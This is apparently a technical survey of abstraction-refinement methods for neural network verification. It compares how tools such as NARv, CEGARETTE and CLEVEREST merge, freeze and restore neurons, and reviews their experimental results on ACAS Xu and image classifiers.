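| Neuron | Incoming weights | Largest weight difference | Value at (1, 0) | Value difference | Score | Maximum output if split off |
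|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 1, −2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 33 |
| v₂ | 4, −1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| v₃ | 2, −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 40 |

Neuron v₁ has the highest score. Splitting it off gives 5·ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + 7·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), whose maximum is 5 + 28 = 33, so one refinement is enough to prove the property.

With a limit of 30, the same split is not enough, because the point (1, 0) is still a spurious counterexample, now with an abstract output of 33. The next split restores the original network. The method has then solved three queries, including one on the full network, which abstraction was meant to avoid.

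Splitting off v₂ would have proved the limit of 30 in one step, although its score is zero. The abstract neuron matches v₂ exactly only because both of its incoming weights come from v₂. Without v₂, the abstract neuron's weights drop to 2 and −2, which removes most of the error for the other two neurons. The score measures how badly the abstract neuron represents v, but not how much error v adds for the other neurons in its group.

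The score also leaves out outgoing weights. At (1, 0), v₁ contributes 5 × 3 = 15 to the excess output and v₃ contributes 4 × 2 = 8, which together make up the gap between 48 and 25. Here the outgoing weights would not change the ranking, but a neuron with a high score and a tiny outgoing weight could be a poor choice to split. In deeper networks, merges in the previous layer add up outgoing weights, so a neuron's weight difference can be large even if its own merge added little to the excess output.

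The counterexample's influence on the choice depends on the network. In this example it has no influence, because v₁ gets the highest score at every possible counterexample. The largest weight difference for v₁ is 3, compared with 2 for v₃. For non-negative inputs, the value of v₁ is never greater than that of v₃, so the value difference for v₁ is at least as large.

In other networks, the choice of which neuron to split off depends on the counterexample. Suppose the output is ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), again for inputs between 0 and 1, and the limit is 4.5. The merged network is 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which exceeds the limit at both (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). The first point leads to splitting off ReLU(x₂) and the second to splitting off ReLU(x₁). Counterexamples therefore guide this refinement in a way they do not guide BaBSR's, although removing a counterexample may take several splits.

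### When the order of merging matters

The score can select a neuron in any layer, but the guarantee N̄ ≥ N̄′ depends on the order of the merges. Elboher and colleagues say the order does not matter within a group, which is correct as long as the neurons in the previous layer are still separate. *Abstraction and Refinement* shows that merges in neighbouring layers can produce different networks depending on which layer is merged first.

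For example, let an input x ≥ 0 feed two neurons, a and b, each with weight 1. Neuron c receives a + 3b, neuron d receives 2a + b, and the output is c + d. The real output is 4x + 3x = 7x.

- If a and b merge first, the merged neuron has weights 4 to c and 3 to d. Merging c and d then keeps the larger weight and doubles its effect, for an output of 8x.
- If c and d merge first, they receive 2a + 3b, and the output is 10x. Merging a and b afterwards leaves it at 10x.

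Both results are valid over-approximations. If the verifier starts with the 8x network and splits a and b apart, only c and d are still merged, and the output rises to 10x. A refinement step can therefore make the abstraction looser, although the result is still sound and the loop still ends. Starting with the 10x network avoids this, because splitting a and b leaves the output at 10x and splitting c and d lowers it to 7x.

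Undoing the merges in reverse order also avoids the problem. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) makes this order a condition of its main theorem. However, this order restricts which neuron can be split next, and that may not be the highest-scoring one.

### Results on ACAS Xu

In 2020, Elboher and colleagues combined their method with the verifier Marabou and compared the combination with Marabou alone, with a limit of 20 hours per query. They first checked two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They then tested robustness at 20 inputs per network, allowing each coordinate to change by up to 0.1. The medians cover only queries that Marabou solved both with and without the method.

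| | Two properties | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 90 | 900 |
| Solved with abstraction | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time with abstraction | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Median time for Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Average size of final abstract network | 385 neurons | 104.4 neurons |
| Size of original network | 310 neurons | 310 neurons |

On the two properties, abstraction solved 23 more queries than Marabou alone and reduced the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes. On robustness, it was much faster for most queries but left 95 unsolved, compared with 7 for Marabou alone. The speedup saved little time, because Marabou alone usually needed only seconds on these queries.

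The choice of robustness queries probably helped the abstract networks. Elboher and colleagues picked inputs where the network's chosen advice scored clearly better than the second-best option, and checked only whether the second-best could overtake it. A loose bound is often enough to prove a property with such a wide margin. The reported times cover only Marabou's work on the queries, not the time needed to build and refine the abstract networks. That omission could matter a lot for a query that takes 0.026 seconds, though it matters little for one that takes 17 minutes.

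Later tests of the same method gave very different results. In 2022, Elboher and colleagues ran it on 900 robustness queries with a two-hour limit, and it timed out on 116. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* tested it on robustness properties that Elboher and colleagues had proposed in 2020, using the same time limit and processor model, and reported 397 queries solved and 501 timeouts. On a digit classifier with 320 hidden neurons, the method solved 230 queries and timed out on 716, even with a limit of three days per query.

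### Why larger networks were easier to verify

The final networks for the two ACAS Xu properties had on average 75 more neurons than the originals, yet Marabou verified them much faster. Elboher and colleagues suggest this is because many of the original neurons were still merged. The rewriting can increase the 300 hidden neurons to 1,200, so a final network of 385 neurons is about a third of the size it could reach without merging.

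The number of neurons is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a verifier only needs to split unstable ones. Merging can make neurons stable because it raises the inputs of inc neurons, which may then stay positive throughout the region, and lowers those of dec neurons, which may then stay negative. If x₁ is between 0.5 and 1 in the three-neuron network, v₁ and v₃ are unstable, but the merged neuron's input, 4x₁ − x₂, is always at least 1. Elboher and colleagues did not report how many neurons were unstable, so it is unclear how much this effect contributed.

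### How coarse the first network should be

Elboher and colleagues tested two ways to build the first abstract network. One merges as many neurons as possible. The other, which they call indicator-guided abstraction, samples inputs from the region and merges neurons until a sampled input violates the property in the abstract network. At each step, it merges the two neurons whose incoming weights are most similar, measured by their largest weight difference.

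They expected the second approach to save time by avoiding refinements, but merging as much as possible was almost always faster. They suggest that the coarse networks were so easy to verify that the extra rounds took little time. A very loose network also has many spurious counterexamples, so the verifier can usually find one quickly.

Starting with too coarse a network can add much less verification time than starting with too fine a one. Suppose each additional neuron doubled the time a query takes. All the earlier queries combined would then take less time than the last one, so starting too coarse would at most double the total time. Starting with ten more neurons than necessary would multiply the time by about a thousand. Real queries don't scale this regularly, but the same reasoning applies whenever the time grows quickly with network size.

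As published, the indicator-guided algorithm returns the network produced by the merge that caused the violation instead of undoing that merge, which may also have hurt its performance. When the property is true, the first query is therefore certain to produce a spurious counterexample, unless the algorithm runs out of neurons to merge before causing a violation.

The three-neuron example with a limit of 30 shows how this can go wrong. The largest weight differences are 3 for v₁ and v₂, 1 for v₁ and v₃, and 2 for v₂ and v₃, so the algorithm merges v₁ and v₃ first. The resulting network has a maximum of exactly 30, which proves the property. But (1, 0) does not violate the limit in this network, so if it is the only sample, the algorithm merges again and returns the network with a maximum of 48. Refinement then uses its score to split off v₁ instead of v₂, so the method never returns to the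 network that proves the property.

*Abstraction and Refinement* reached the opposite conclusion about starting from the coarsest abstract network. It tested both approaches on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries at each of four radii, with a one-hour limit. The original networks have 300 hidden neurons.

| Radius | Indicator-guided: solved, average time, final hidden neurons | Merging as much as possible: solved, average time, final hidden neurons |
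|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 892, 629 s, 860 | 884, 1,373 s, 828 |
| 0.02 | 815, 1,185 s, 882 | 731, 1,980 s, 824 |
| 0.03 | 497, 2,331 s, 887 | 368, 2,836 s, 784 |
| 0.04 | 327, 2,742 s, 884 | 233, 3,035 s, 684 |

Starting from the coarsest network still led to smaller final networks, but it was slower and solved fewer queries at every radius, probably because it needed so many refinements. The algorithm splits off one neuron per round, so growing from 24 hidden neurons to about 800 takes almost 800 rounds, each with a new query. In the 2020 robustness tests, the final networks averaged only 104 neurons, and most queries probably needed few refinements or none, since the median time was 0.026 seconds.

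*Abstraction and Refinement* attributes the large final networks mainly to the initial rewriting, which can turn 300 hidden neurons into 1,200. After 400 merges, such a network would still have 800, more than twice as many as the original.

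## Other ways to abstract a network and restore it

Merging neurons with very different incoming weights can raise the output far above its true value. *Abstraction and Refinement* therefore also shrinks the network by replacing neurons with constants. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* keeps the merging but adjusts the property to allow for the error. Ostrovsky and colleagues delete whole blocks of neurons from convolutional networks. All three use neuron ranges, which the original merging does not need.

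### Replacing a neuron with a constant

NARv, the tool presented in *Abstraction and Refinement*, has two abstraction steps, each with an inverse:

- Merge combines two neurons that push the output in the same direction, much as Elboher and colleagues do. Split separates them again.
- Freeze deletes a neuron's incoming connections and replaces its value with a constant. Recover restores the neuron and its connections.

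The constant is the neuron's upper bound if the neuron is inc (raising its value raises the output) and its lower bound if it is dec. NARv multiplies the constant by the outgoing weights, adds the results to the next layer's biases and removes the neuron.

Freezing an inc neuron v is sound for the following reasons:

1. Let u be an upper bound on v over the input region. For every input x in the region, v(x) ≤ u.
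2. Replacing v(x) with u therefore raises the neuron's value or leaves it unchanged.
3. Since v is inc, this cannot lower the output.

The argument works for negative incoming values too, unlike the one for merging. But it covers only the region for which the ranges hold.

A network with two hidden neurons, p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(1 − x), and output p + q always returns 1 for x between 0 and 1. Merging p and q gives 2·ReLU(x + 1), which reaches 4. Freezing both at their upper bound of 1 gives the constant 2. Interval arithmetic gives the same bound, because it also treats p and q as independent.

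Merging can also give a tighter bound than freezing. For x between 0 and 1, the output ReLU(x) + ReLU(1.1x) − ReLU(2x) never exceeds 0.1. Merging the two neurons with positive outgoing weights gives 0.2x, which is at most 0.2. Freezing ReLU(x) at its maximum of 1 gives 1 − 0.9x, which reaches 1 at x = 0. Merging gives the tighter bound here because the merged neuron still depends on x.

NARv computes all the ranges once, by running ReluVal on the original network. These ranges are safe to use for freezing, even though merges in early layers can push later neurons outside them. A frozen neuron has no incoming connections, so freezing it before or after those merges produces the same network. We can therefore treat the freezes as if they came first, from the last hidden layer backwards. Freezing a neuron does not change any values in earlier layers, so the original ranges remain valid for each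 freeze. The merges that follow can only raise the output further.

To decide what to abstract next, NARv picks the neuron whose range has the lowest midpoint, assuming that it contributes least to the output. It then estimates how much accuracy each possible step would lose. For Freeze, the estimate is the distance from the midpoint to the constant. For Merge, it is the sum of the two midpoints, each multiplied by the relative change in that neuron's incoming weights.

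In the three-neuron example with a true maximum of 25, v₁ has the range [0, 1] and the lowest midpoint, 0.5. The estimated loss is 0.5 for freezing v₁, about 0.67 for merging it with v₂ and about 0.37 for merging it with v₃. NARv would choose the lowest estimate and merge v₁ with v₃, which raises the maximum to 30, although freezing v₁ would leave it at 25. The estimate reflects the error at typical values, but a proof depends on the largest output.

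### Choosing what to restore

After a spurious counterexample, NARv calculates a profit for each step it could reverse. For a frozen neuron, the profit is the difference between the constant and the neuron's real value at the counterexample. For a merged neuron, it is the difference between the merged value and the sum of the original neurons' values. NARv reverses the step with the highest profit.

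Suppose we want to prove that p + q stays below 1.5, and NARv has frozen both neurons at 1, so the abstract output is always 2. The verifier returns x = 1 as a counterexample. At this input p is 1, so its profit is 0, while q is 0, so its profit is 1. NARv therefore recovers q, which changes the abstract output to 1 + ReLU(1 − x). The output is now 1 at x = 1, which removes the counterexample, but it is still 2 at x = 0. At x = 0, p has a profit of 1, and recovering it restores the original network. If the verifier had returned x = 0 first, NARv would have recovered p before q.

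The published formula is less convincing for merged neurons. If two identical neurons both have the value 5, merging them is exact, yet the profit of splitting them is |10 − 5| = 5. If their values are 1 and 3 and the merged value is 4, the profit is 0, even though the merge raises both values. The formula also does not include outgoing weights, and neither does the score that Elboher and colleagues use.

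NARv keeps reversing steps until the abstract network no longer violates the property at the counterexample. Checking this takes one ordinary evaluation of the network, so NARv can restore many neurons before it runs the verifier again. Elboher and colleagues run the verifier again after each neuron they split off. Each refined network's output in NARv is no higher than the previous one's, so the same counterexample cannot come back, and NARv therefore meets the strict definition of CEGAR.

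This guarantee depends on the order in which NARv restores neurons. NARv keeps a graph of which abstraction steps depend on others. A merge depends on the merges that produced its two neurons and on earlier merges in neighbouring layers. Every step also depends on earlier freezes in later layers. NARv may reverse a step only if no remaining step depends on it. This rule is less restrictive than undoing all the steps in reverse order, so NARv can usually use the profit function to choose among several steps.

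*Abstraction and Refinement* tested NARv, with Marabou as its underlying verifier, on the same 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries per radius as the method of Elboher and colleagues. The 2022 table compares NARv with the faster, indicator-guided version of that method.

| Radius | NARv: solved, average time, final hidden neurons | Elboher and colleagues: solved, average time, final hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
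| 0.01 | 888, 50 s, 271 | 892, 629 s, 860 |
| 0.02 | 881, 88 s, 210 | 815, 1,185 s, 882 |
| 0.03 | 893, 105 s, 212 | 497, 2,331 s, 887 |
| 0.04 | 886, 169 s, 229 | 327, 2,742 s, 884 |

At the smallest radius, the older method solved four more queries than NARv but took more than 12 times as long on average. At the largest radius, NARv solved 559 more than the older method. NARv's final networks had 10% to 30% fewer hidden neurons than the originals. NARv also starts from a smaller rewritten network and can restore many neurons between queries, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement comes from Freeze.

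Abstraction helped most on hard queries. On a digit classifier with 512 hidden neurons, Marabou solved all 25 queries at radius 0.02 with or without NARv, but NARv increased the average time from 60 to 100 seconds. At radius 0.05, with a limit of ten hours per query, Marabou solved 7 queries alone and 20 with NARv. The choice of verifier mattered more than the abstraction on this network. Planet, another exact verifier, solved all 25 alone in an average of 1,276 seconds, which NARv reduced to 586.

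The ranking was reversed on a CIFAR-10 network with 600 hidden neurons. Marabou solved 34 of 48 queries with NARv and 16 without it, while Planet solved 21 with NARv and 1 without it.

### Computing explanations on an abstract network

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses network refinement to explain a prediction by finding a set of input features, such as pixels, that is enough to determine the predicted class. If these features keep their values, the class must stay the same however the others vary within a given radius. The explanation is minimal if no single feature can be left out of the set.

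A simple search starts with all the features in the explanation and tries to remove them one at a time. Each attempt requires one verification query, so a digit image with 784 pixels takes 784 queries. Bassan and colleagues run most of these queries on smaller networks.

Their abstraction resembles Freeze, but it uses both ends of each removed neuron's range. It turns each bias in the next layer into a range that covers everything the removed neurons could contribute. For example, if we remove q from the network p + q, the output becomes ReLU(x) + [0, 1]. The abstract network outputs a set that always contains the original output, so the method does not need inc and dec labels or copies of neurons.

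For each feature, the search proceeds as follows:

1. Let the feature vary along with those already removed, and build an abstract network for this query. The first one keeps 10% of the neurons.
2. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score is at least as high as the upper bound on every other score, leave the feature out of the explanation.
3. Otherwise take a counterexample and run the original network on it. If the class really changes, keep the feature.
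4. If the counterexample is spurious, restore another 10% of the neurons and try again, up to the full network.

The counterexample determines whether to refine but not which neurons to restore. After a success, the search keeps the network the same size for the next feature, because each removed feature makes later queries harder.

Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a three-input, two-class network and a simplified form of merging. They fix only the third input. With all three hidden neurons merged, the score ranges are [4, 28] and [17, 59], which overlap. Merging only two of the neurons gives [8, 22] and [37, 55], which don't overlap, proving that the third input alone is enough to determine the class.

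On average, abstraction reduced the time to find an explanation from 208 to 122 seconds for digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 for CIFAR-10 photographs and from 23,504 to 10,235 for traffic signs. When the search had to stop after 100 seconds, explanations for digits averaged 204 pixels with abstraction and 409 with the full network.

Some of this gain comes from using a smaller network rather than from refining it. A network fixed at 50% of its neurons produced digit explanations of 286 pixels in the same time, so refinement clearly helped there. On CIFAR-10, a network fixed at 90% produced explanations of 311 pixels, compared with 308 for refinement. Even there, refinement helps because nobody needs to know the best size in advance.

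Individual queries were faster on the smaller networks, but not dramatically. For digits, the average query took 0.08 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 0.25 seconds with 90%. For traffic signs, the averages were 1.9 and 15.7 seconds, respectively. The proof that the final explanation is minimal assumes that the verifier can settle every query on the full network. If it can't, the explanation is still sufficient but may contain unnecessary features.

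### Changing the property along with the network

CEGARETTE, the method in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, merges and splits neurons as Elboher and colleagues do, but also raises c, the property's limit on the output. If the abstract output is at least d higher than the original output on every input, any input that pushes the original output above c also pushes the abstract output above c + d. The verifier can therefore check the abstract network against c + d instead of c, which excludes some spurious counterexamples.

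In the paper's example, an input x between 20 and 21 feeds two hidden neurons with weights 10 and 1, and these feed the output with weights 3 and 4. The output is 34x, which is at most 714, so the network satisfies the property that its output never exceeds 800. Merging the two neurons gives 7·ReLU(10x) = 70x, which lies between 1,400 and 1,470, so every input is a spurious counterexample.

CEGARETTE computes d by subtracting an upper bound on the original output from a lower bound on the abstract output. Here d = 1,400 − 714 = 686, which raises the limit to 1,486. The abstract output never exceeds that limit, so the proof succeeds without refinement.

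But the proof did not need the abstract network, because the upper bound of 714 is already below 800. The same is true whenever CEGARETTE raises the limit and proves the property:

1. Let u be the upper bound on the original output and l the lower bound on the abstract output, with d = l − u > 0.
2. If the proof succeeds, the abstract output never exceeds c + l − u.
3. The abstract output is always at least l, so l ≤ c + l − u, which means u ≤ c.

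The bound on the original output is therefore enough to prove the property. If u > c instead, every input violates the raised limit, and the verifier may return any of them. If d is zero, the limit does not change.

A bound on the difference between the two outputs at the same input could be more useful. In the example, this difference is 70x − 34x = 36x, which is at least 720 instead of 686. Such a bound might help even when u is too loose to prove the property, but computing it requires analysing both networks together.

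The experiments fit this explanation. On 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries, CEGARETTE solved 397 when it computed the output bounds with interval arithmetic, the same number as the method of Elboher and colleagues. It solved 833 with DeepPoly and 851 with ReluVal's symbolic intervals. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* attributes the improvement to the raised limit. A fairer baseline would first check whether the bounds on the original output already prove the property, but the paper does not include one.

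The table compares the number of solved queries, using symbolic intervals for CEGARETTE. The digit queries had a limit of three days each.

| Networks | Elboher and colleagues | CEGARETTE |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 hidden neurons | 397 | 851 |
| Digits, 144 hidden neurons in 5 layers | 396 | 576 |
| Digits, 320 hidden neurons in 6 layers | 230 | 718 |
| Digits, 224 hidden neurons in 15 layers | 595 | 529 |

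CEGARETTE solved 65% more queries in total than the older method, but fewer on the deepest network. On the ACAS Xu queries that both methods solved, the older method was faster on 272 and CEGARETTE on 115. The older method needed fewer refinement steps on 73 of these queries, and CEGARETTE on 2. On the digit networks, CEGARETTE needed fewer steps on 467 queries and the older method on 7.

### Cutting away part of a convolutional network

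A neuron in a convolutional layer depends only on a small patch of the previous layer. A max-pooling layer, which often follows, keeps the largest value from each small group of neurons. If a verifier disconnects a neuron in a late layer, it can often delete many of the earlier neurons that fed it. In a fully connected network it could delete almost none of them, because they would still feed the rest of the layer.

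Ostrovsky and colleagues build their abstract network in four steps:

1. Find the last convolutional or max-pooling layer that comes before any fully connected layer.
2. Compute a range for each neuron in this layer.
3. Disconnect these neurons from the earlier layers and let each take any value in its range.
4. Delete all the earlier neurons that no longer affect the output.

The smallest test network has 2,719 neurons. The abstraction reduces it to 36 free inputs, a hidden layer of 40 ReLUs and 10 outputs. It replaces the earlier layers with a range for each free input. This loses the relations between the inputs, so the verifier may consider combinations of values that no real image produces.

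Because the result depends so heavily on the ranges, Ostrovsky and colleagues also developed a tighter linear relaxation for max-pooling. For example, if a is in [0, 4] and b is in [0, 2], the true maximum of the two at a = 1 and b = 2 is 2. The best combination of earlier relaxations they cite allows values up to 2.67 at that point, while their upper bound, 2 + a/2, allows values up to 2.5.

Each refinement step reconnects one neuron and restores the earlier neurons that feed it. The order comes from a score that does not use the counterexample. Ostrovsky and colleagues tested five such scores:

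- how close the neuron is to the centre of its layer;
- its average value over the test images;
- its value for the image in the query;
- its average value over test images of the same class;
- a combined measure of its average values for all classes.

The order in which neurons were restored made little difference. In a test on 100 queries, ordering neurons by the average over the same class solved 77, each of the other four scores solved 75, and random order solved 73.

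The first counterexample could provide little guidance. When all the neurons in the chosen layer are disconnected, no pixel affects the abstract output, so the verifier can return any image in the region. Comparing the values it assigned to the free inputs with the real values for that image would still show which neurons are wrong, but the method does not use this information.

Ostrovsky and colleagues ran 900 robustness queries on three digit-recognition networks, with a one-hour limit per query. Their method solved 573, compared with 506 for Marabou alone. On the queries that both solved, it took 84.3% as long as Marabou on average. The table shows the stage at which the method reached its answers.

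| Answer | While computing ranges | First abstract network | Partly restored network | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property holds | 147 | 349 | 17 | 13 |
| Real counterexample | 0 | 9 | 5 | 33 |

Only 22 of the 573 answers came from a partly restored network. Almost all the proofs required no refinement, and most real counterexamples appeared only after the method had restored the full network. Ostrovsky and colleagues conclude that gradual refinement is ineffective. A method that went straight from the first abstract network to the full one might have done almost as well.

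### What the abstract network still knows

The methods differ in how much they remember about the neurons they remove and in how much they restore at once.

| Method | What it removes | What it keeps | What refinement restores | What the counterexample decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues | Differences between merged neurons | Largest or smallest incoming weights, summed outgoing weights | One neuron per query | When to refine and which neuron |
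| *Abstraction and Refinement* | Differences between merged neurons, and whole neurons | The same weights, and one end of each frozen neuron's range | As many neurons as it takes to remove the counterexample | When to refine, which neurons and how many |
| *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* | Differences between merged neurons | The same weights, and a lower bound on the added output | Merged neurons, with a new limit | When to refine and which neuron |
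| Ostrovsky and colleagues | The layers before a chosen layer | The range of each neuron in that layer | One neuron and the earlier neurons that feed it | When to refine |
| Bassan and colleagues | A share of the hidden neurons | Both ends of each removed neuron's range | 10% of the neurons | When to refine |

Two methods can keep the same range for a neuron and still lose different information. Suppose a hidden neuron h, with range [0, 1], feeds two neurons in the next layer, each with weight 1, and the output is the first minus the second, which is always 0. If a verifier disconnects h as Ostrovsky and colleagues do, h becomes a free input, but both neurons still receive the same value, so the output remains 0.

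NARv has to copy h first, because h raises the output through one neuron and lowers it through the other. Freezing both copies sets the inc copy to 1 and the dec copy to 0, which raises the output to 1. But freezing removes h from the query, while a free input remains a variable that the verifier has to handle.

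## Cutting the cost of repeated verification of abstract networks

Each round of network refinement splits one or more merged neurons and sends the resulting network to a complete verifier, which starts its search from scratch even though the network may differ from the previous one by a single neuron. Range refinement avoids this repeated work because a branch-and-bound verifier that splits a neuron keeps the cases it has already proved and continues with the rest.

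Zhao and colleagues avoid most of the verifier calls by using a fast attack to look for spurious counterexamples. Elboher and colleagues still make these calls but reuse some of what the verifier has already ruled out.

### Testing before verifying

Because coarse abstract networks usually have many spurious counterexamples, CLEVEREST, the method of Zhao and colleagues, adds a quick test to the refinement loop:

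1. Build an abstract network.
2. Run a gradient attack on the abstract network.
3. If the attack finds a counterexample, evaluate the original network on it. If the violation is real, stop with SAT. Otherwise refine the abstract network and return to step 2.
4. If the attack finds nothing, run the verifier. If it answers UNSAT, the property holds. If it returns a counterexample, check it and refine as in step 3, then return to step 2.

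The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), a common way to find inputs that a classifier mislabels. It starts at a random input in the region and repeatedly moves each coordinate by a fixed step in the direction that increases a loss. If a coordinate leaves its range, PGD moves it back to the edge. Zhao and colleagues use ten random starts with ten steps each, and each step is a quarter of the coordinate's range.

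The usual loss for attacking a classifier measures classification error, which doesn't suit properties such as an upper limit on one output. Zhao and colleagues instead build the loss from the property. They write the desired property as a list of conditions yᵢ > cᵢ, all of which must hold, and define

J(x) = −∏ max(yᵢ − cᵢ, 0).

Each factor is the margin by which one condition holds. J is negative as long as every condition holds, and it reaches its maximum, 0, when one fails. The product also steers the attack towards the condition closest to failing. If two conditions hold by margins of 1 and 10, the gradient of the first margin counts ten times as much as that of the second.

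Suppose we want to prove that the output of the three-neuron example stays below 40. The fully merged network is 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. In the required form, the condition is 40 − y > 0, so the loss is −max(40 − y, 0). If the attack starts at the centre, (0.5, 0.5), the output is 18. The loss increases with x₁ and decreases with x₂, so the first step moves to (0.75, 0.25), where the output is 33, and the second to (1, 0), where it is 48.

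This is the same spurious counterexample as before, and splitting off v₁ removes it again. The next attack fails, and the verifier then proves the property in one call instead of the two it would have needed without the attack.

An attack can also miss counterexamples. If it starts at (0.1, 0.9), the merged neuron is inactive and the gradient is zero, so the attack never moves. Random restarts make this less likely to matter. A missed counterexample slows verification but cannot cause a wrong answer, because only the verifier can prove a property.

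### Choosing the first network with an attack

Zhao and colleagues also use the attack to decide how coarse the first abstract network should be. Their attack-guided abstraction merges one pair of neurons at a time, starting with the most similar pair. After each merge, it checks the inputs collected from earlier attacks, and if none violates the property, it attacks the new network. When it finds a violation, it returns the network from before that merge.

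The indicator-guided abstraction of 2020, by contrast, checks only a fixed set of random inputs and keeps the merge that causes the violation.

In the three-neuron example with a limit of 30, the older method therefore skips the network that would prove the property. The attack-guided method undoes the last merge and returns that network, so the first call to the verifier succeeds.

### What each idea contributed

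Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested both ideas, separately and together, on 90 ACAS Xu queries about distant intruders, with a three-hour limit per query. Their baseline was Elboher and colleagues' 2020 tool, which merges as many neurons as possible at the start.

| First abstract network | Attack before each verifier call | Solved | Verifier calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| As coarse as possible | No | 41 | 2.24 |
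| Attack-guided | No | 55 | 2.49 |
| As coarse as possible | Yes | 61 | 1.09 |
| Attack-guided | Yes | 62 | 1.00 |

On queries that both the baseline and the full method solved, the full method took 2,076 seconds on average, 42% less than the baseline's 3,584. A test took 0.26 seconds on average, compared with 1,006.94 seconds for verification.

Testing and the attack-guided start each considerably raised the number of solved queries on their own, but adding the attack-guided start to testing solved only one more. The attack-guided start improved speed more than testing did. On queries that both versions being compared solved, it gave an average speedup of 2.23 without testing and 2.17 with it. Adding tests gave a speedup of 1.09 with the coarsest start and 1.64 with the attack-guided one.

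Testing saved so little time with the coarsest start partly because the baseline made few calls. The 2020 algorithm splits off one neuron per round, but Zhao and colleagues describe a refinement step that keeps splitting neurons until the counterexample is gone. One such step often undoes many merges when it starts from the coarsest network, but only a few when it starts from the attack-guided network. This explains why the number of calls rose from 2.24 to 2.49 with the attack-guided start, even though the queries took less time.

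The savings were also limited because all 90 properties hold, so the verifier has to run at least once on each. Testing can remove only the calls before the last one, and the last call is on the largest network. If verification time grows quickly with network size, that final call takes most of the total time.

This limit doesn't apply to false properties, because an attack can disprove them without the verifier. On 900 robustness queries, adding tests to the attack-guided version raised the number solved from 860 to 877, with an average speedup of 29.5. Almost all of these queries have real counterexamples. An attack on the original network might have found many of them without any abstraction, and α-β-CROWN runs such an attack before it attempts a proof. The experiment doesn't include such an attack as a baseline, so it doesn't show how much the abstract network helped.

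The 2020 robustness tests also used 20 inputs per network and a radius of 0.1. If the queries were the same, most of the very fast answers were probably counterexamples rather than proofs.

Zhao and colleagues did not test the indicator-guided start because the 2020 experiments had found it slower than merging as much as possible. *Abstraction and Refinement* later found it faster. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the attack-guided start's benefit comes from the attack and how much from undoing the last merge.

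### Wrong answers on abstract networks

The gap between the baseline's 41 solved queries and the other method's 62 is partly due to the baseline's wrong UNSAT answers for abstract networks on 28 of the 90 queries. Zhao and colleagues confirmed these errors by checking every intermediate network with another sound and complete tool, and did not count these queries as solved. The baseline failed to answer the remaining 21 queries within three hours.

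Adding testing to the same coarse start eliminated wrong answers but left 29 queries unsolved. The rise from 41 to 61 is therefore at least partly due to avoiding wrong answers, which fits the small speedup of 1.09. The increase from 55 to 62 with the attack-guided start better measures the time testing saves, because neither version gave wrong answers.

All 90 properties are true, so the wrong answers about abstract networks happened to lead to correct conclusions about the original ones. On a false property, the same fault could have produced a false proof that an unsafe network was safe. The 2020 results on these properties may also include correct answers that rest on faulty proofs.

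Refinement loops are especially vulnerable to this kind of error. If the verifier wrongly answers SAT, evaluating the counterexample on the original network shows that it is not real. But the loop stops at the first UNSAT answer without checking it. Each abstract network that has a spurious counterexample gives the verifier another chance to wrongly answer UNSAT.

Rounding is a plausible cause because the errors occur in networks that mix very small and very large weights. For example, if a solver allows an error of 10⁻⁶ in a neuron's value and the neuron's outgoing weight is 10⁷, the output can be wrong by 10. Merging neurons can make such a mix more likely because it adds their outgoing weights.

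Testing prevented these errors because the attack found the counterexamples before the verifier ran. However, testing does not check the final UNSAT answer, on which the proof depends.

A separate program could check that answer if the verifier produced a proof. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a proof in two parts. One shows that the abstract network satisfies the property, and the other shows that it over-approximates the original network. Marabou can already produce the first part. For the second, the paper uses an abstraction that replaces removed neurons with bias ranges, as Bassan and colleagues do.

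In its example, the method removes three neurons with ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45 to the output, so the checker confirms that the abstract network's output bias includes this range. Checking such calculations requires no search, so the checker can use exact arithmetic, which would be too slow for the verifier.

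To save time, the loop would produce a proof only after an ordinary verification run has returned UNSAT. If it could not produce both parts, it would refine the network and continue. According to the paper, smaller networks should have smaller proofs, but the method had not been implemented as of June 2025.

### Carrying over excluded branches

If a round does need the verifier, the next round can reuse some of the verifier's work. Marabou splits neurons, which creates a tree of cases. In 2022, Elboher and colleagues applied residual reasoning, a technique from earlier verification research, to neural networks. It records branches of the tree that contain no violation and, after refinement, uses these records to skip branches in the new tree.

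For example, take two inputs between 0 and 1 and the network

ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(2x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

The original network's maximum output is 3, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 3.5. Call the first two neurons a and b. Suppose the verifier has merged the last two neurons, then merged a and b into m = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂). The abstract network then computes 2m + 4x₂.

- If m is active, the output is 2x₁, which is at most 2. This branch contains no violation.
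- If m is inactive, the output is 4x₂, which reaches 4 at (0, 1). The original network outputs 3 there, so this counterexample is spurious.

Refinement now restores a and b. The branch with m active contained no violation, so residual reasoning stores the rule that a and b cannot both be active in a counterexample. If the verifier fixes a as active, it can immediately fix b as inactive.

The rule is sound for the following reasons:

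1. An input that makes a and b active also makes m active, because m's weighted sum is at least as large as theirs.
2. The verifier has shown that the abstract output stays within the limit whenever m is active.
3. The refined output is never higher than the abstract output, so it stays within the limit too.

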